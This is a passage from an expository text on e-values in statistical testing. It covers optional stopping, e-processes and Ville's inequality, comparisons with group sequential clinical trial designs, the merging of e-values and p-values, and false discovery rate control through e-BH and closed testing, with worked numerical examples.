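For a = 1 and α = 0.05, the best λ is 1.645, which is also the cutoff of the ordinary test. The e-value then reaches 20 at a cutoff of X = 2.06. With a = 2, the best possible cutoff is 2.17. In the worked example, these cutoffs give 66% and 63% power, respectively. Reaching 80% power takes 1.36 and 1.46 times the ordinary test's sample size, compared with at least 1.75 times for the exponential. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues prove that the cutoff for a = 1, with the best λ, is never higher than that of an ordinary test at level α/2.72.

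Part of the gain comes from tuning the e-value to one level. With λ = 1.645, the e-value for a = 1 rises so slowly that it reaches 100 only at X = 3.73. It therefore supports a claim at the 1% level in 11% of studies, compared with 27% for the likelihood ratio. Raising λ to 2 gives a better balance, with 62% power at the 5% level and 36% at the 1% level, but its power at the 0.5% level is 11%, compared with 19% for the likelihood ratio. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues therefore suggest a = 1 for researchers who expect to use a narrow range of levels, and larger values of a, up to the exponential, for those who have little idea which level they will need.

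They also average e-values over three choices of λ, suited to the levels 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. At X = 2.4, the averages for a = 1 and a = 2 give post-hoc p-values of 0.037 and 0.038, so both allow rejection at the 5% level. The exponential average gives 0.060. At X = 3, the average for a = 2 gives 0.009 and the exponential average gives 0.013.

These are e-values, so the level may depend on the data as long as λ and a do not. The guarantee is exact when X is exactly normal. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues designed the method mainly for data with an unknown variance, where X is normal only in the large-sample limit, so the guarantee also holds only in that limit. They give no bound on how badly the guarantee can fail in a finite sample.

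## Stopping early and collecting more data

The power figures so far are for a single analysis at a planned sample size, but many researchers look at their data earlier. Ramdas and Wang describe a psychologist whose experiment takes an hour per subject and who checks the p-value after every few subjects. If she stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, her final sample size depends on the data, and the p-value's type I error guarantee no longer holds.

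### What repeated looks do to a p-value

Suppose the null hypothesis is true, the data are normal, and the researcher runs a two-sided 5% test after each equal-sized batch of data. The table gives the probability that at least one of the tests rejects.

| Number of looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Peter Armitage and two colleagues published figures like these in 1969. Five separate experiments would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five looks at one growing data set produce one less often, because successive looks share much of their data. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the standardised sum X eventually passes any fixed threshold under the null hypothesis. An old name for collecting data until the result is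 significant is "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas and Wang add that researchers rarely report in a published article how they decided to stop, so readers cannot correct for it.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* simulates 50,000 trials of a treatment that has no effect. A one-sided 2.5% test, repeated at 20 looks, rejected the null hypothesis in 14.8% of them. Normal theory predicts 12% to 13%, and the excess probably comes from the earliest looks, where 10 patients per arm are too few for the normal approximation. A Bayesian rule that stops once the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5% gave false positives in 13.5% of trials.

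### Multiplying bets

A sceptic who bets against the null hypothesis can stop at any time, because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average. Suppose a coin is fair under the null hypothesis and lands heads 60% of the time under the alternative. Each head multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average multiplier is 1 if the coin is fair and below 1 if it favours tails, so the bet also tests the composite null hypothesis that the chance of heads is at most one half.

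After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the sceptic has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 times the original stake. The one-sided p-value for the same result is 0.028, low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if she had planned exactly 100 tosses. An e-value of 7.5 is too low to reject at that level, but she may keep tossing. Another 60 heads in the next 100 tosses would raise the e-value to 56, while 50 heads would lower it to 0.97, leaving her with slightly less than her original stake.

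The general rule needs one condition. Let E₁, E₂, … be the multipliers from successive tosses or batches of data, and suppose that each Eₜ averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis *given everything observed before it*. Start with M₀ = 1 and set Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × Eₜ. Once the past is known, Mₜ₋₁ is just a number, so

𝔼[Mₜ | past] = Mₜ₋₁ × 𝔼[Eₜ | past] ≤ Mₜ₋₁.

On average, then, the sceptic's wealth never grows under the null hypothesis. Now let her adopt the rule of quitting as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α and keeping the money. Quitting amounts to using the multiplier 1 from then on, which is also a valid e-value, so her wealth after n rounds still averages at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it is 1/α or more with probability at most α. But she holds that much after n rounds exactly when M has reached 1/α at some point along the way. Since this is true for every n, it follows that

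Pr(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

By *Ville's inequality*, a researcher testing at the 5% level can check M after every observation, for as long as she likes, and reject the first time it reaches 20.

An *e-process* is a running sequence of evidence whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the researcher stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the data so far. The products above are e-processes. For a composite null hypothesis, Chugg and colleagues describe an e-process as the smallest wealth among many simultaneous games played on the same data, one against each distribution in the null.

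The sceptic may also change the bet between tosses, as long as she sets each one before seeing its outcome. If she doesn't know how biased the coin is, she can predict each toss from the earlier ones, giving heads the probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). This is valid against the null hypothesis of an exactly fair coin, but she ends up with less because she has to learn the bias. Her wealth would be 0.9 after 60 heads in 100 tosses and 4.9 after 120 in 200, compared with 7.5 and 56 for the sceptic who guessed 60% at the start.

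Monitoring also recovers some of the lost power described in the previous section. In the study designed for 80% power, the likelihood-ratio e-value is at least 20 at the end 52% of the time. Some studies that end below 20 were above it earlier, so a researcher who monitors continuously and stops at 20 has about 66% power. If the effect is real, her study ends on average after 70% of the planned measurements. Her type I error rate rises from 0.7% to 3.3%, still within the 5% limit.

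### Why a fresh e-value at each look is not enough

A sequence can have a valid e-value at every sample size and still not be an e-process. For example, a researcher might compute the all-or-nothing e-value for the two-sided 5% test at each look. This e-value is 20 if the test rejects and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1 under the null hypothesis at any planned sample size. If she stops at the first rejection, its average under the null is 20 times the false positive rate in the table above. That average is 2.8 with five looks, 3.9 with ten and 20 with no limit on the number of looks.

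A researcher can make a subtler mistake with the normal e-value exp(λX − λ²/2). As the previous section showed, λ = 2.45 lets it reach 20 at the smallest possible X, also 2.45. If she keeps this λ and recomputes X after every measurement, she rejects as soon as X passes 2.45, which is certain to happen eventually. The valid procedure keeps the bet per measurement constant. For measurements with standard deviation σ and a guessed mean of μ, λ is then μ√n/σ, which grows with the sample. If μ is half of σ, she needs an X of at least 3.10 after 100 measurements and 5.30 after 400 to reach 20.

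Chugg and colleagues note that log-optimal e-values for a composite null hypothesis, constructed separately for each sample size, do not in general form an e-process.

Whether an e-process remains valid also depends on the information used to decide when to stop. Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, test the null hypothesis that the terms in a sequence of zeros and ones are independent with the same probabilities. One of their e-processes uses only a score for how unusual each term is given the earlier ones. They simulated 10,000 sequences under the null and stopped each at the first run of five zeros. This e-process averaged 1.39 when stopped, because the stopping rule used information in the raw sequence that the scores leave out. A second e-process, built on the raw sequence, averaged 0.25.

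### Starting another study because the first looked promising

A researcher may also finish a study as planned and then decide, based on its result, to run another. Statisticians call this *optional continuation*.

In an example from Chugg and colleagues, a trial of 50 patients gives p = 0.1. The researchers' boss finds this promising and pays for 30 more. A p-value recalculated from all 80 patients is not valid. If the researchers used a one-sided 5% test and extended the trial whenever the first p-value fell between 0.05 and 0.20, their type I error rate would be about 7%. Standard ways of combining two p-values do not help either, because they assume that the second study takes place whatever the first one finds.

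Chugg and colleagues then change the example so that the boss hears the exact p-value and cancels the extension. The sample is now the 50 patients originally planned, but the p-value of 0.1 is still invalid because the researchers would have continued after a different result. Under the null hypothesis, a valid p-value is 0.1 or lower at most 10% of the time. The p-value from the first 50 patients already reaches that limit, and the possible extensions add more chances to finish at 0.1 or lower.

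With e-values, the researchers multiply the e-values from the two trials. The second e-value has to be valid given the first trial's data, which it is if the patients are new and the researchers choose the bet before seeing those patients' results. (E-values computed from the same data have to be averaged instead.) Nobody needs to know how the boss decides. Ramdas and Wang prove that the same holds for e-processes, that the researchers can design the second e-process after the first has stopped, and that they can repeat this as often as they like.

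With an e-value for a batch of 50 patients, a researcher can decide after the batch whether to collect more data (optional continuation), but can't stop at patient 30, because the e-value is defined only for the whole batch. Stopping partway through a study requires an e-process. One e-value per study is enough if the researcher ends every study at its planned size and decides only whether to run the next one.

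In talk slides hosted by VVSOR, the Dutch society for statistics and operations research, Grünwald calls the all-or-nothing e-value "hopeless" for optional continuation, because a single result that narrowly misses significance permanently reduces the product of e-values to 0.

The product is evidence against a null hypothesis that all the studies share. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* cautions that the hypothesis is rarely identical across studies, because populations, endpoints and definitions differ. If a drug works in adults but not in children, the product of the e-values from an adult trial and a paediatric trial can be large without supporting any claim about children.

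### Running p-values and past maxima

Readers who want a p-value from a study that was monitored throughout can use a running p-value, or *p-process*, a sequence that is a valid p-value at every stopping time. The usual way to get one is to divide 1 by the highest value an e-process has reached so far, which is valid by Ville's inequality. This p-value never rises. If the coin sceptic's wealth peaks at 56 and later drops to 5, the running p-value stays at 1/56, or 0.018.

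A calibrator turns a p-process into an e-process, because a p-process is a valid p-value whenever the researcher stops. An ordinary p-value recomputed at each look is invalid at a data-dependent stopping time, so calibrating it does not produce an e-process.

It is tempting to report the peak of 56 itself as the evidence. However, the running maximum of an e-process is not an e-process. When the bets are small, the maximum exceeds a number m with probability close to 1/m under the null hypothesis, so its average is about

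1 + ∫₁^∞ (1/m) dm = ∞,

for the same reason that 1/P has an infinite average. A researcher may still reject at a level fixed in advance if the maximum ever reached 1/α. But she may not multiply the maximum by the next study's e-value or use it to pick a level afterwards.

An *adjuster* corrects the maximum. It is an increasing function A with

∫₁^∞ A(m)/m² dm ≤ 1,

and substituting p = 1/m turns this into the condition for a calibrator. Shafer's calibrator, p^(−1/2) − 1, becomes the adjuster √m − 1, which turns a peak of 56 into an e-value of 6.5. A peak has to reach 441 for the adjusted value to be 20. In return, the adjusted value never falls, so it insures the sceptic against later losses. Choe and Ramdas prove that it also solves the problem of the run of five zeros. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the maximum is *ever* large, so it does not matter what information prompted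 the researcher to stop.

The highest wealth reached during a trial can be far above the final wealth. In 1965, researchers compared four operations for duodenal ulcer in 400 patients, 100 for each operation. Seven patients died after operation A, and one each after B and C. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* reanalyses these deaths by pairing patients from the two groups being compared, in a simulated order because the original order is lost. Each pair in which only the A patient died multiplies the wealth by 1.727, and each pair in which only the other patient died multiplies it by 0.273. Because the death counts are the same, A against B and A against C end with the same wealth, 1.727⁷ × 0.273 = 12.5. The highest wealth was 15.3 for A against B but 45.8 for A against C, where all seven deaths after A came before the single death after C. Someone monitoring with a threshold of 40 (α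 = 0.025) would have stopped and rejected the null hypothesis only in the second comparison.

### The cost compared with planned interim looks

Clinical trials have dealt with repeated looks since the 1970s through *group sequential designs*. The statistician plans the interim looks in advance and raises the threshold at each so that the total type I error is α. In the O'Brien–Fleming design, for example, a trial that has collected a fraction t of its data stops if X is at least c/√t. The threshold is very strict early on and close to the ordinary one at the end. With 20 looks and α = 0.025, the final threshold c is 2.145, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

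*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* compares this design with an e-process. Patients enter in pairs, one on the treatment and one on the control. After each pair, the e-process is multiplied by 1 + λ if only the treated patient responds, by 1 − λ if only the control patient does, and by 1 otherwise. In the main example, the response rate is 30% with the control and 45% with the treatment, and the trial stops at 200 patients per arm if it has not rejected the null hypothesis earlier. The paper tests each rule on 50,000 simulated trials in which the treatment works and 50,000 in which it does not.

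| Rule, with 20 looks | False positives | Power | Average patients per arm if the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated 2.5% test, no correction | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |
| Group sequential | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Bayesian, threshold tuned by simulation | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |

A single test of all 200 patients per arm would have about 88% power. The group sequential design has about 2 percentage points less power and uses 30% fewer patients on average. The e-process reduces the number of patients by the same share but has 16 points less power. If the treatment has no effect, neither method reduces the number much, because almost all trials run to the end.

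A wider comparison used 20,000 simulated trials for each of 18 designs, which combined three control response rates, three effect sizes and either 5 or 20 looks. The e-process had less power than the group sequential design in all 18, by about 2 to 28 percentage points. The gap was largest for an improvement in response rate from 30% to 40% with 5 looks, where the e-process had 26% power and the group sequential design 55%. It was smallest for an improvement from 10% to 30% with 20 looks, where both had more than 98%. Going from 5 looks to 20 narrowed most of the gaps by a few points.

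A larger simulation has 2,000 patients in each arm and a treatment that lowers mortality from 25.7% to 22.9%, as dexamethasone did in a large COVID-19 trial. The e-process has 31% power, compared with about 54% for a single ordinary test.

The power also depends on λ. In the main example, the best value is 0.31. Setting λ to 0.1 cuts the power to 12%, and setting λ to 0.5 cuts the power to 59%.

The paper understates the power of the group sequential design when there is a look after every pair of patients. It reports 10% power, against 75% for the e-process, but the boundary it used was badly tuned, with a type I error of 4.3%, well above the 2.5% target. For normal data under continuous monitoring, the correct value of c is 2.24, and the power is about 86%, the same as with 20 looks. The real advantage of the e-process is that its threshold of 40 stays valid when the looks are unplanned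 or the trial goes beyond its planned size.

### Where sequential tests save data

A test saves more data if it also stops when the evidence favours the null hypothesis, as Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* from the 1940s does. Ramdas and Wang apply it to the coin example, where the alternative is a 60% chance of heads. A test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses for a type I error of 5% and a power of 95%. The sequential test multiplies the e-value by 1.2 for each head and 0.8 for each tail, as above, and rejects the null hypothesis at 20 or accepts it at 1/20. In 10,000 simulated runs, it had a type I error of 4% and a power of 96%, and it stopped after an average of 138 tosses if the coin was fair and 139 if it landed heads 60% of the time.

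If the chance of heads is 60%, the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio is also an e-process, so reaching the lower boundary of 1/20 means that a bet against the alternative has multiplied its stake by 20. Wald proved that no test with error rates as low has a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis. The average can still be large when neither hypothesis is true. The sequential test takes 235 tosses on average for a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, and like the fixed test it rejects the null only about half the time. It takes 76 on average for a coin that lands heads 65% of the time.

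Clinical trials can use the same idea to stop testing a weak treatment. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* simulates a treatment that raises the response rate by 3 points, where doctors consider any improvement below 10 points worthless. A second e-process, which measures evidence against an improvement of 10 points or more, reached its threshold of 10 in 54% of trials with up to 300 patients per arm. Half of those trials stopped by the 108th pair of patients.

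### Keeping the planned power

Every test that limits its type I error to α under unlimited looks comes from some e-process. Ramdas and Wang's proof defines a process that is 0 until the test rejects and 1/α afterwards. Group sequential designs therefore come from e-processes too, and the gap in the simulations is due to the choice of bets. The simulated e-process keeps part of its error allowance for looks after patient 200, which never take place.

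A researcher with one planned test can construct bets that form an e-process with exactly the power of that test. At any point in the study, she calculates the probability, under the null hypothesis and given the data so far, that the planned test will reject at the end, and divides it by α. At the start the probability is α, so the process starts at 1. At the end it is 1/α if the test rejects and 0 if it does not. In between, new data leave the probability unchanged on average under the null hypothesis, so each step is a fair bet. Nick Koning and Sam van Meer develop this construction in *Anytime Validity is Free*.

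She gives up early rejection. Suppose the normal test has 80% power and a final cutoff of 1.645, and halfway through the study the standardised sum of the data so far is 3. The probability that the planned test will reject is then 0.75 under the null hypothesis, so the e-process is 15. The likelihood ratio at the same point is 42, and a researcher using it could already have stopped and rejected. With normal data, the planned test is never certain to reject before the last measurement, so the e-process cannot reach 20 before then. She may stop at 15 and report a valid e-value, but she cannot reject at the 5% level.

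Statisticians who design clinical trials already use the probability in this construction, which they call the *conditional error*. In an *adaptive design*, they may change the rest of a trial after seeing interim data, for example by enlarging the sample, as long as the new second stage has a type I error no higher than the conditional error. If the sum halfway is 2 instead of 3, the conditional error is 0.37, so the researcher may replace the second half of the study with any test at the 37% level, on as many new patients as she likes.

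*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that adaptive designs are mathematically equivalent to e-value tests. If the conditional error after the first stage is A, the first e-value is A/α. The second is 1/A if the second stage rejects and 0 otherwise, so their product is either 1/α or 0.

One such design, due to Fisher, would have helped the researchers whose first trial gave p = 0.1. It rejects the null hypothesis if the product of the two p-values is at most 0.0087, so they would have needed a p-value of 0.087 or less in the second trial. They could have chosen the size of the second trial after seeing the result of the first, but they would have had to adopt the product rule before the first trial.

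Brannath and Fischer point out that many e-value tests have a type I error rate below α. In the simulated trials, the e-process had a rate of 1.2% when 2.5% was allowed. If the researcher knows the null distribution of her e-values, she can convert them into an adaptive design that rejects whenever the e-value test does and sometimes when it does not. But the improved test's final e-value is either 1/α or 0, so it has the drawbacks of any all-or-nothing e-value.

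## Combining results and testing many hypotheses

Multiplying e-values is safe only if each one is still an e-value given the data behind the earlier ones. Results that share data usually fail this condition. If three teams analyse the same survey, or one trial measures eight outcomes on the same patients, the e-values depend on one another, possibly in unknown ways, but researchers can still average them.

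### Averaging e-values

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are related. For K e-values and a true null hypothesis, therefore,

𝔼[(E₁ + … + E_K)/K] = (𝔼[E₁] + … + 𝔼[E_K])/K ≤ 1.

Averaging K e-values is equivalent to a sceptic dividing one unit of money equally among K bets. Unequal shares also work if the sceptic fixes them in advance. If each e-value tests a different null hypothesis, the average tests the claim that all the nulls are true.

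Multiplying e-values of 30 and 10 from independent studies gives 300, while averaging them gives 20. But if the e-values come from shared data, their product may not be an e-value. For example, the all-or-nothing e-value for α = 0.05, which is 20 when p ≤ 0.05 and 0 otherwise, can average 1 under the null hypothesis, but its square then averages 20.

Vovk and Wang prove that no other symmetric rule, meaning one that ignores the order of the e-values, does essentially better than the average. Suppose a symmetric rule combined 30 and 10 into 25 instead of their average, 20. Take two e-values that equal 30 and 10, in random order, with probability 1/20 and are otherwise both 0. Each has an expected value of 20/20 = 1, so both are valid. The rule's result has an expected value of at least 25/20 = 1.25, so it is not an e-value.

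The same construction works for any list of numbers whose average is above 1. If the average is at most 1, the numbers can appear in random order every time, and a symmetric rule that returned more than 1 for them would have an expected value above 1. A symmetric rule therefore can't return more than the larger of the average and 1. The word "essentially" is needed because other rules can return more than the average when their result is at most 1. For example, a rule that always returns 1 exceeds any average below 1.

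One compromise between the product and the average of independent e-values is the average of the products of all pairs. For e-values of 30, 10 and 0, the product is 0, the average is 13.3 and the average of the pairwise products is 100.

### Merging p-values

The average of several p-values is not in general a p-value. Let P₁ be uniform, and let P₂ equal 0.10 − P₁ when P₁ is below 0.10 and P₁ otherwise. Both are valid p-values, but their average is exactly 0.05 whenever P₁ is below 0.10, so it is 0.05 or less 10% of the time. Twice the average of several p-values is always a valid p-value, because the average is a p*-value.

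The *Bonferroni* rule multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K. A family of rules due to Bernhard Rüger generalises it by multiplying the k-th smallest p-value by K/k, for a k chosen in advance. All these rules are valid under any dependence, but which one gives the smallest result depends on the data:

| Four p-values | Bonferroni | Twice the second smallest | Twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
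| 0.004, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Vovk and Wang find no simple counterpart for p-values to their result on averaging e-values. They show that Bonferroni is admissible, meaning that no valid rule improves on it everywhere, and they describe the general picture as very complicated.

Fisher's method combines independent p-values into one p-value, computed from their product. Vovk and Wang compared it with multiplying e-values in a simulation of up to 10,000 normal observations, each treated as a separate small experiment. The true mean was −0.1, the standard deviation was 1, and the null hypothesis was a mean of 0. They used the likelihood ratios of a mean of −0.1 to a mean of 0 as e-values and compared their product with the reciprocal of Fisher's p-value, taking medians over 100 runs.

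The product of the e-values was smaller than the Vovk–Sellke bound for Fisher's p-value for about the first 2,000 observations, then caught up and exceeded it. No calibrator in the κ family can return a value above that bound. Vovk and Wang conclude that multiplication beats the standard p-value methods, but add that their conclusion would have been different if the goal had been a good p-value.

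Fisher's method is weak at detecting many small effects. Stouffer's method, which adds the normal scores behind the p-values, is better suited to these data. After 2,000 observations, its typical p-value is about 1 in 258,000, while the typical product of e-values is about 22,000. Under the Vovk–Sellke bound, that p-value converts to an e-value of at most about 7,600. The better method therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to report a p-value or an e-value.

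The e-values also had the advantage of being calculated from the true mean. When Vovk and Wang instead averaged the product over a standard normal distribution of possible means, the result was smaller, but it caught up with Fisher's method by the end of the 10,000 observations.

Averaging works badly here because each likelihood ratio has an expected value of only 1.01 under the alternative, and the average therefore stays near 1.01 however many observations there are. Multiplication works well for many weak, independent results, while averaging is better for combining a few strong results that may depend on each other.

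### Two error rates

A researcher who tests 100 true null hypotheses at the 5% level, with independent data, has a 99.4% chance of at least one false rejection. Let R be the number of hypotheses she rejects and F the number of those that are true. The *family-wise error rate* is Pr(F ≥ 1), the probability of at least one false rejection. The *false discovery rate* is 𝔼[F/R], the expected share of rejections that are false, with F/R counted as 0 if she rejects nothing.

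The family-wise error rate suits a drug trial, where one false claim could harm patients, while the false discovery rate suits a search through thousands of genes, where a list of 100 discoveries is useful even if five are wrong. If every null hypothesis is true, the two rates are equal, because every rejection is then false and F/R is 1 whenever there is at least one rejection.

Bonferroni's rule bounds the family-wise error rate by testing each of K hypotheses at level α/K. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* of 1995 is the standard method for the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/K, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values.

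This procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. Under other kinds of dependence the bound is α multiplied by

ℓ_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K,

which is 2.9 for 10 hypotheses, 5.2 for 100 and 9.8 for 10,000. The *Benjamini–Yekutieli* correction of 2001 therefore runs the same procedure at level α/ℓ_K.

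### The e-BH procedure

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) presents e-BH, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the reciprocals of the e-values. To test K hypotheses with a target false discovery rate of α, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. The procedure needs no correction for dependence among the e-values.

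The proof is short. If e-BH rejects R hypotheses, every rejected e-value is at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K for each of them. The false discovery proportion F/R adds up 1/R over the true null hypotheses that the procedure rejects. It is therefore at most the sum of αE/K over all K₀ true null hypotheses, rejected or not. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so

𝔼[F/R] ≤ αK₀/K ≤ α.

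The proof uses only sums of expected values, so it holds under any dependence.

Suppose a researcher tests ten hypotheses at a false discovery rate of 0.05 and obtains e-values of 250, 120, 80 and 60 and six e-values of 1. The threshold for the k-th largest is 200/k, so the first four thresholds are 200, 100, 66.7 and 50. The fourth e-value passes its threshold and no later one does, so she rejects four hypotheses. If the other nine e-values were all 1, she would not reject the hypothesis with an e-value of 60, because its threshold would be 200. The number of rejections depends only on the last e-value to pass its threshold, so she would still reject all four if the largest e-value were 150.

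A researcher who has only p-values could convert them to e-values with a calibrator and then run e-BH. The table shows how small the k-th smallest p-value must be to pass each threshold in this example.

| k | e-value needed | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli | Mixture calibrator, then e-BH | Shafer's calibrator, then e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
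| 2 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | 0.00012 | 0.00010 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | 0.00021 | 0.00022 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | 0.00030 | 0.00038 |

For four rejections, the calibrated p-values must be about 20 times smaller than Benjamini–Yekutieli requires, although both methods allow any dependence. This is because Benjamini–Yekutieli is e-BH with a better-suited calibrator. In this example the calibrator returns 200 for p-values up to 0.0017, 100 up to 0.0034, 66.7 up to 0.0051, and so on down to 20 at 0.017, and 0 above that. It integrates to 1, and every nonzero value it returns is one of the e-BH thresholds. A generic calibrator puts much of its integral on e-values between the thresholds or below the lowest one.

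Wang and Ramdas expect little from e-BH when the e-values are only converted p-values. It is more useful when e-values are easy to construct and p-values are not. In their example, a researcher looks for skilled traders using each trader's monthly ratio of payoff to investment. Without skill, a trader's expected ratio is at most 1 given the past, so the product of the monthly ratios is an e-value, even though traders change strategies and all react to the same market.

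The proof also holds if the researcher discards hypotheses for any reason after seeing the e-values, as long as every hypothesis she rejects has an e-value of at least K/(αR), where K is still the number of original hypotheses. If her e-values are approximate and average up to 1.1 under the null hypothesis, the false discovery rate is at most 1.1α.

An analyst who knows an e-value's null distribution can enlarge the e-value before applying e-BH. The procedure compares e-values with a fixed list of thresholds, so it effectively rounds each one down to the nearest threshold, or to 0 if it is below them all. For example, an e-value of 60 might count as 50 and one of 15 as 0. The analyst may multiply the e-value by any factor that keeps its average after rounding at or below 1 under the null. Wang and Ramdas report that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in stylised settings.

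### E-values as weights

If P is a p-value and E is an independent e-value for the same hypothesis, then P/E is a valid p-value. The proof is the same as for the randomised p-value U/E, with P in place of the random number U.

A study with p = 0.03 and an independent study with e = 4 therefore combine into p = 0.0075. An e-value of 0.5 would raise the p-value to 0.06. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) recommends this rule when one data set is more informative than the other, and Fisher's method when the two are alike.

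In the normal example, P/E changes more with the second study's result than Fisher's combined p-value does. Suppose the first study gives p = 0.03 and the second study's e-value E uses λ = 2. If the second study's X is 2, P/E is 0.004 and Fisher's method gives 0.006. If X is 1, both give 0.03. If X is 0, P/E is 0.22 and Fisher's method gives 0.08.

When there are many hypotheses, the e-values act as weights. In the weighted Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher divides each p-value by a weight that expresses how promising the hypothesis looked beforehand. The weights must normally average 1, so raising some means lowering others. E-values that are independent of the p-values can be used as weights without averaging 1. Suppose an older data set gives e-values of 5 for four hypotheses and 1 for the other six. If the weights had to average 1, they would become 1.92 and 0.38, and the other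 six p-values would increase. With the e-values as weights, the four p-values are divided by 5 and the other six do not change.

The two data sets must be independent. If P and E may depend on each other, the corresponding rule is twice the smaller of P and 1/E, which gives 0.06 for p = 0.03 and e = 4.

### Choosing the error rate and the level afterwards

Methods published since 2025 allow a researcher to change her plan after seeing her ten e-values. She may have money to follow up only two discoveries, want a stricter significance level because the evidence is strong, or prefer to control the family-wise error rate instead of the false discovery rate.

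**Family-wise error.** *Closed testing* rejects a hypothesis only if it can reject every group that contains it, where the null hypothesis for a group is that all its members are true. A group's e-value can be the average of its members' e-values. The *adjusted* e-value of a hypothesis is then the smallest average among the groups that contain it. In the example, the smallest average for the 250 comes from grouping it with the six 1s, which gives 36.6. The adjusted values for 120, 80 and 60 are 18, 12.3 and 9.4.

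One of the groups consists of exactly the true null hypotheses, though nobody knows which group it is. No true null hypothesis has an adjusted e-value above that group's e-value, whose expected value is at most 1. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, conclude that for any level α̂ chosen from the data,

𝔼[1{at least one false rejection at level α̂} / α̂] ≤ 1.

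This extends the post-hoc guarantee for a single test to a family of tests. After seeing the results, the researcher may choose whether to reject only the first hypothesis at the 5% level or the first three at the 10% level. Holm's method, the usual closed test for p-values, does not allow this choice. Hartog and Lei show that setting the level equal to the smallest adjusted p-value can make the expected value above infinite.

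E-values again lose a lot of power. Vovk and Wang simulated testing many null hypotheses, half of them false, with a single normal observation for each. The mean was −4 for the false null hypotheses, and the e-values were calculated using that mean. With 20 hypotheses, the typical adjusted e-value for a false null hypothesis was about 100, and the reciprocal of Holm's adjusted p-value was about 2,000. With 200 hypotheses, the figures were about 10 and 200. Holm's method would therefore typically reject a false null hypothesis at the 5% level in the larger family, while the e-value would fall short of the threshold of 20. Hartog and Lei agree that when the sample size is fixed and good p-values exist, the advantage of e-values in combining results generally does not make up for their lower power.

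**False discovery rate.** Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, extend closed testing to the false discovery rate. For a set of rejections 𝑅 and a group S of hypotheses, let FDP_S(𝑅) be the share of 𝑅 that lies in S, which is the false discovery proportion if S contains exactly the true null hypotheses. The researcher may reject 𝑅 if

e_S ≥ FDP_S(𝑅)/α for every group S.

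When S is the group of true null hypotheses, this condition bounds the false discovery proportion by αe_S, which has an expected value of at most α, so the false discovery rate is at most α. Conversely, any method that keeps the false discovery rate at or below α satisfies the condition with e_S = FDP_S(𝑅)/α, where 𝑅 is the set it rejects. This e_S is an e-value when S is the group of true null hypotheses. Every method that controls the false discovery rate is therefore a case of this rule, even if it was not defined using e-values.

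If each group's e-value is the average of the e-values in the group, the rule becomes *closed e-BH*, which rejects at least as many hypotheses as e-BH. In the example, rejecting four hypotheses requires a fourth e-value of at least 50 with e-BH but only 29 with closed e-BH.

More than one set can satisfy the condition, and the researcher may choose among them after seeing all the data. For example, she may report only the hypotheses with e-values of 120 and 80, but not only those with 80 and 60. If the null hypotheses with e-values of 60 and the six 1s were all true, one of the two discoveries in the second set would be false. The condition would then require those seven e-values to average at least 0.5/0.05 = 10, but they average 9.4.

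Geneticists often trim a list of significant genes to those with large effects. Doing this after running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can raise the false discovery rate above its nominal level. With the closed rule, they can check whether the shorter list is one of the permitted sets.

She can also switch to the family-wise error rate by replacing FDP_S(𝑅) with 1 if 𝑅 and S overlap and 0 otherwise. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) and *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) introduced these choices independently in April 2025, and the two groups later merged their work. The idea that e-values allow a late choice of level in multiple testing is slightly older, and *Axioms for validity* (2026) traces it to papers by Ramdas, Wang and others from 2020 onward.

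The researcher can choose the level α after seeing the data if the group e-values do not depend on α. In the example, closed e-BH allows all four rejections at a level of 2.7%, compared with 4.2% for plain e-BH. The condition on the e-values excludes some powerful methods. Xu and colleagues also improve the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, and on a data set with 4,289 hypotheses their version makes 145 discoveries instead of 129 at the 5% level. But its calibrator contains α, so the researcher has to fix the level before seeing the data.

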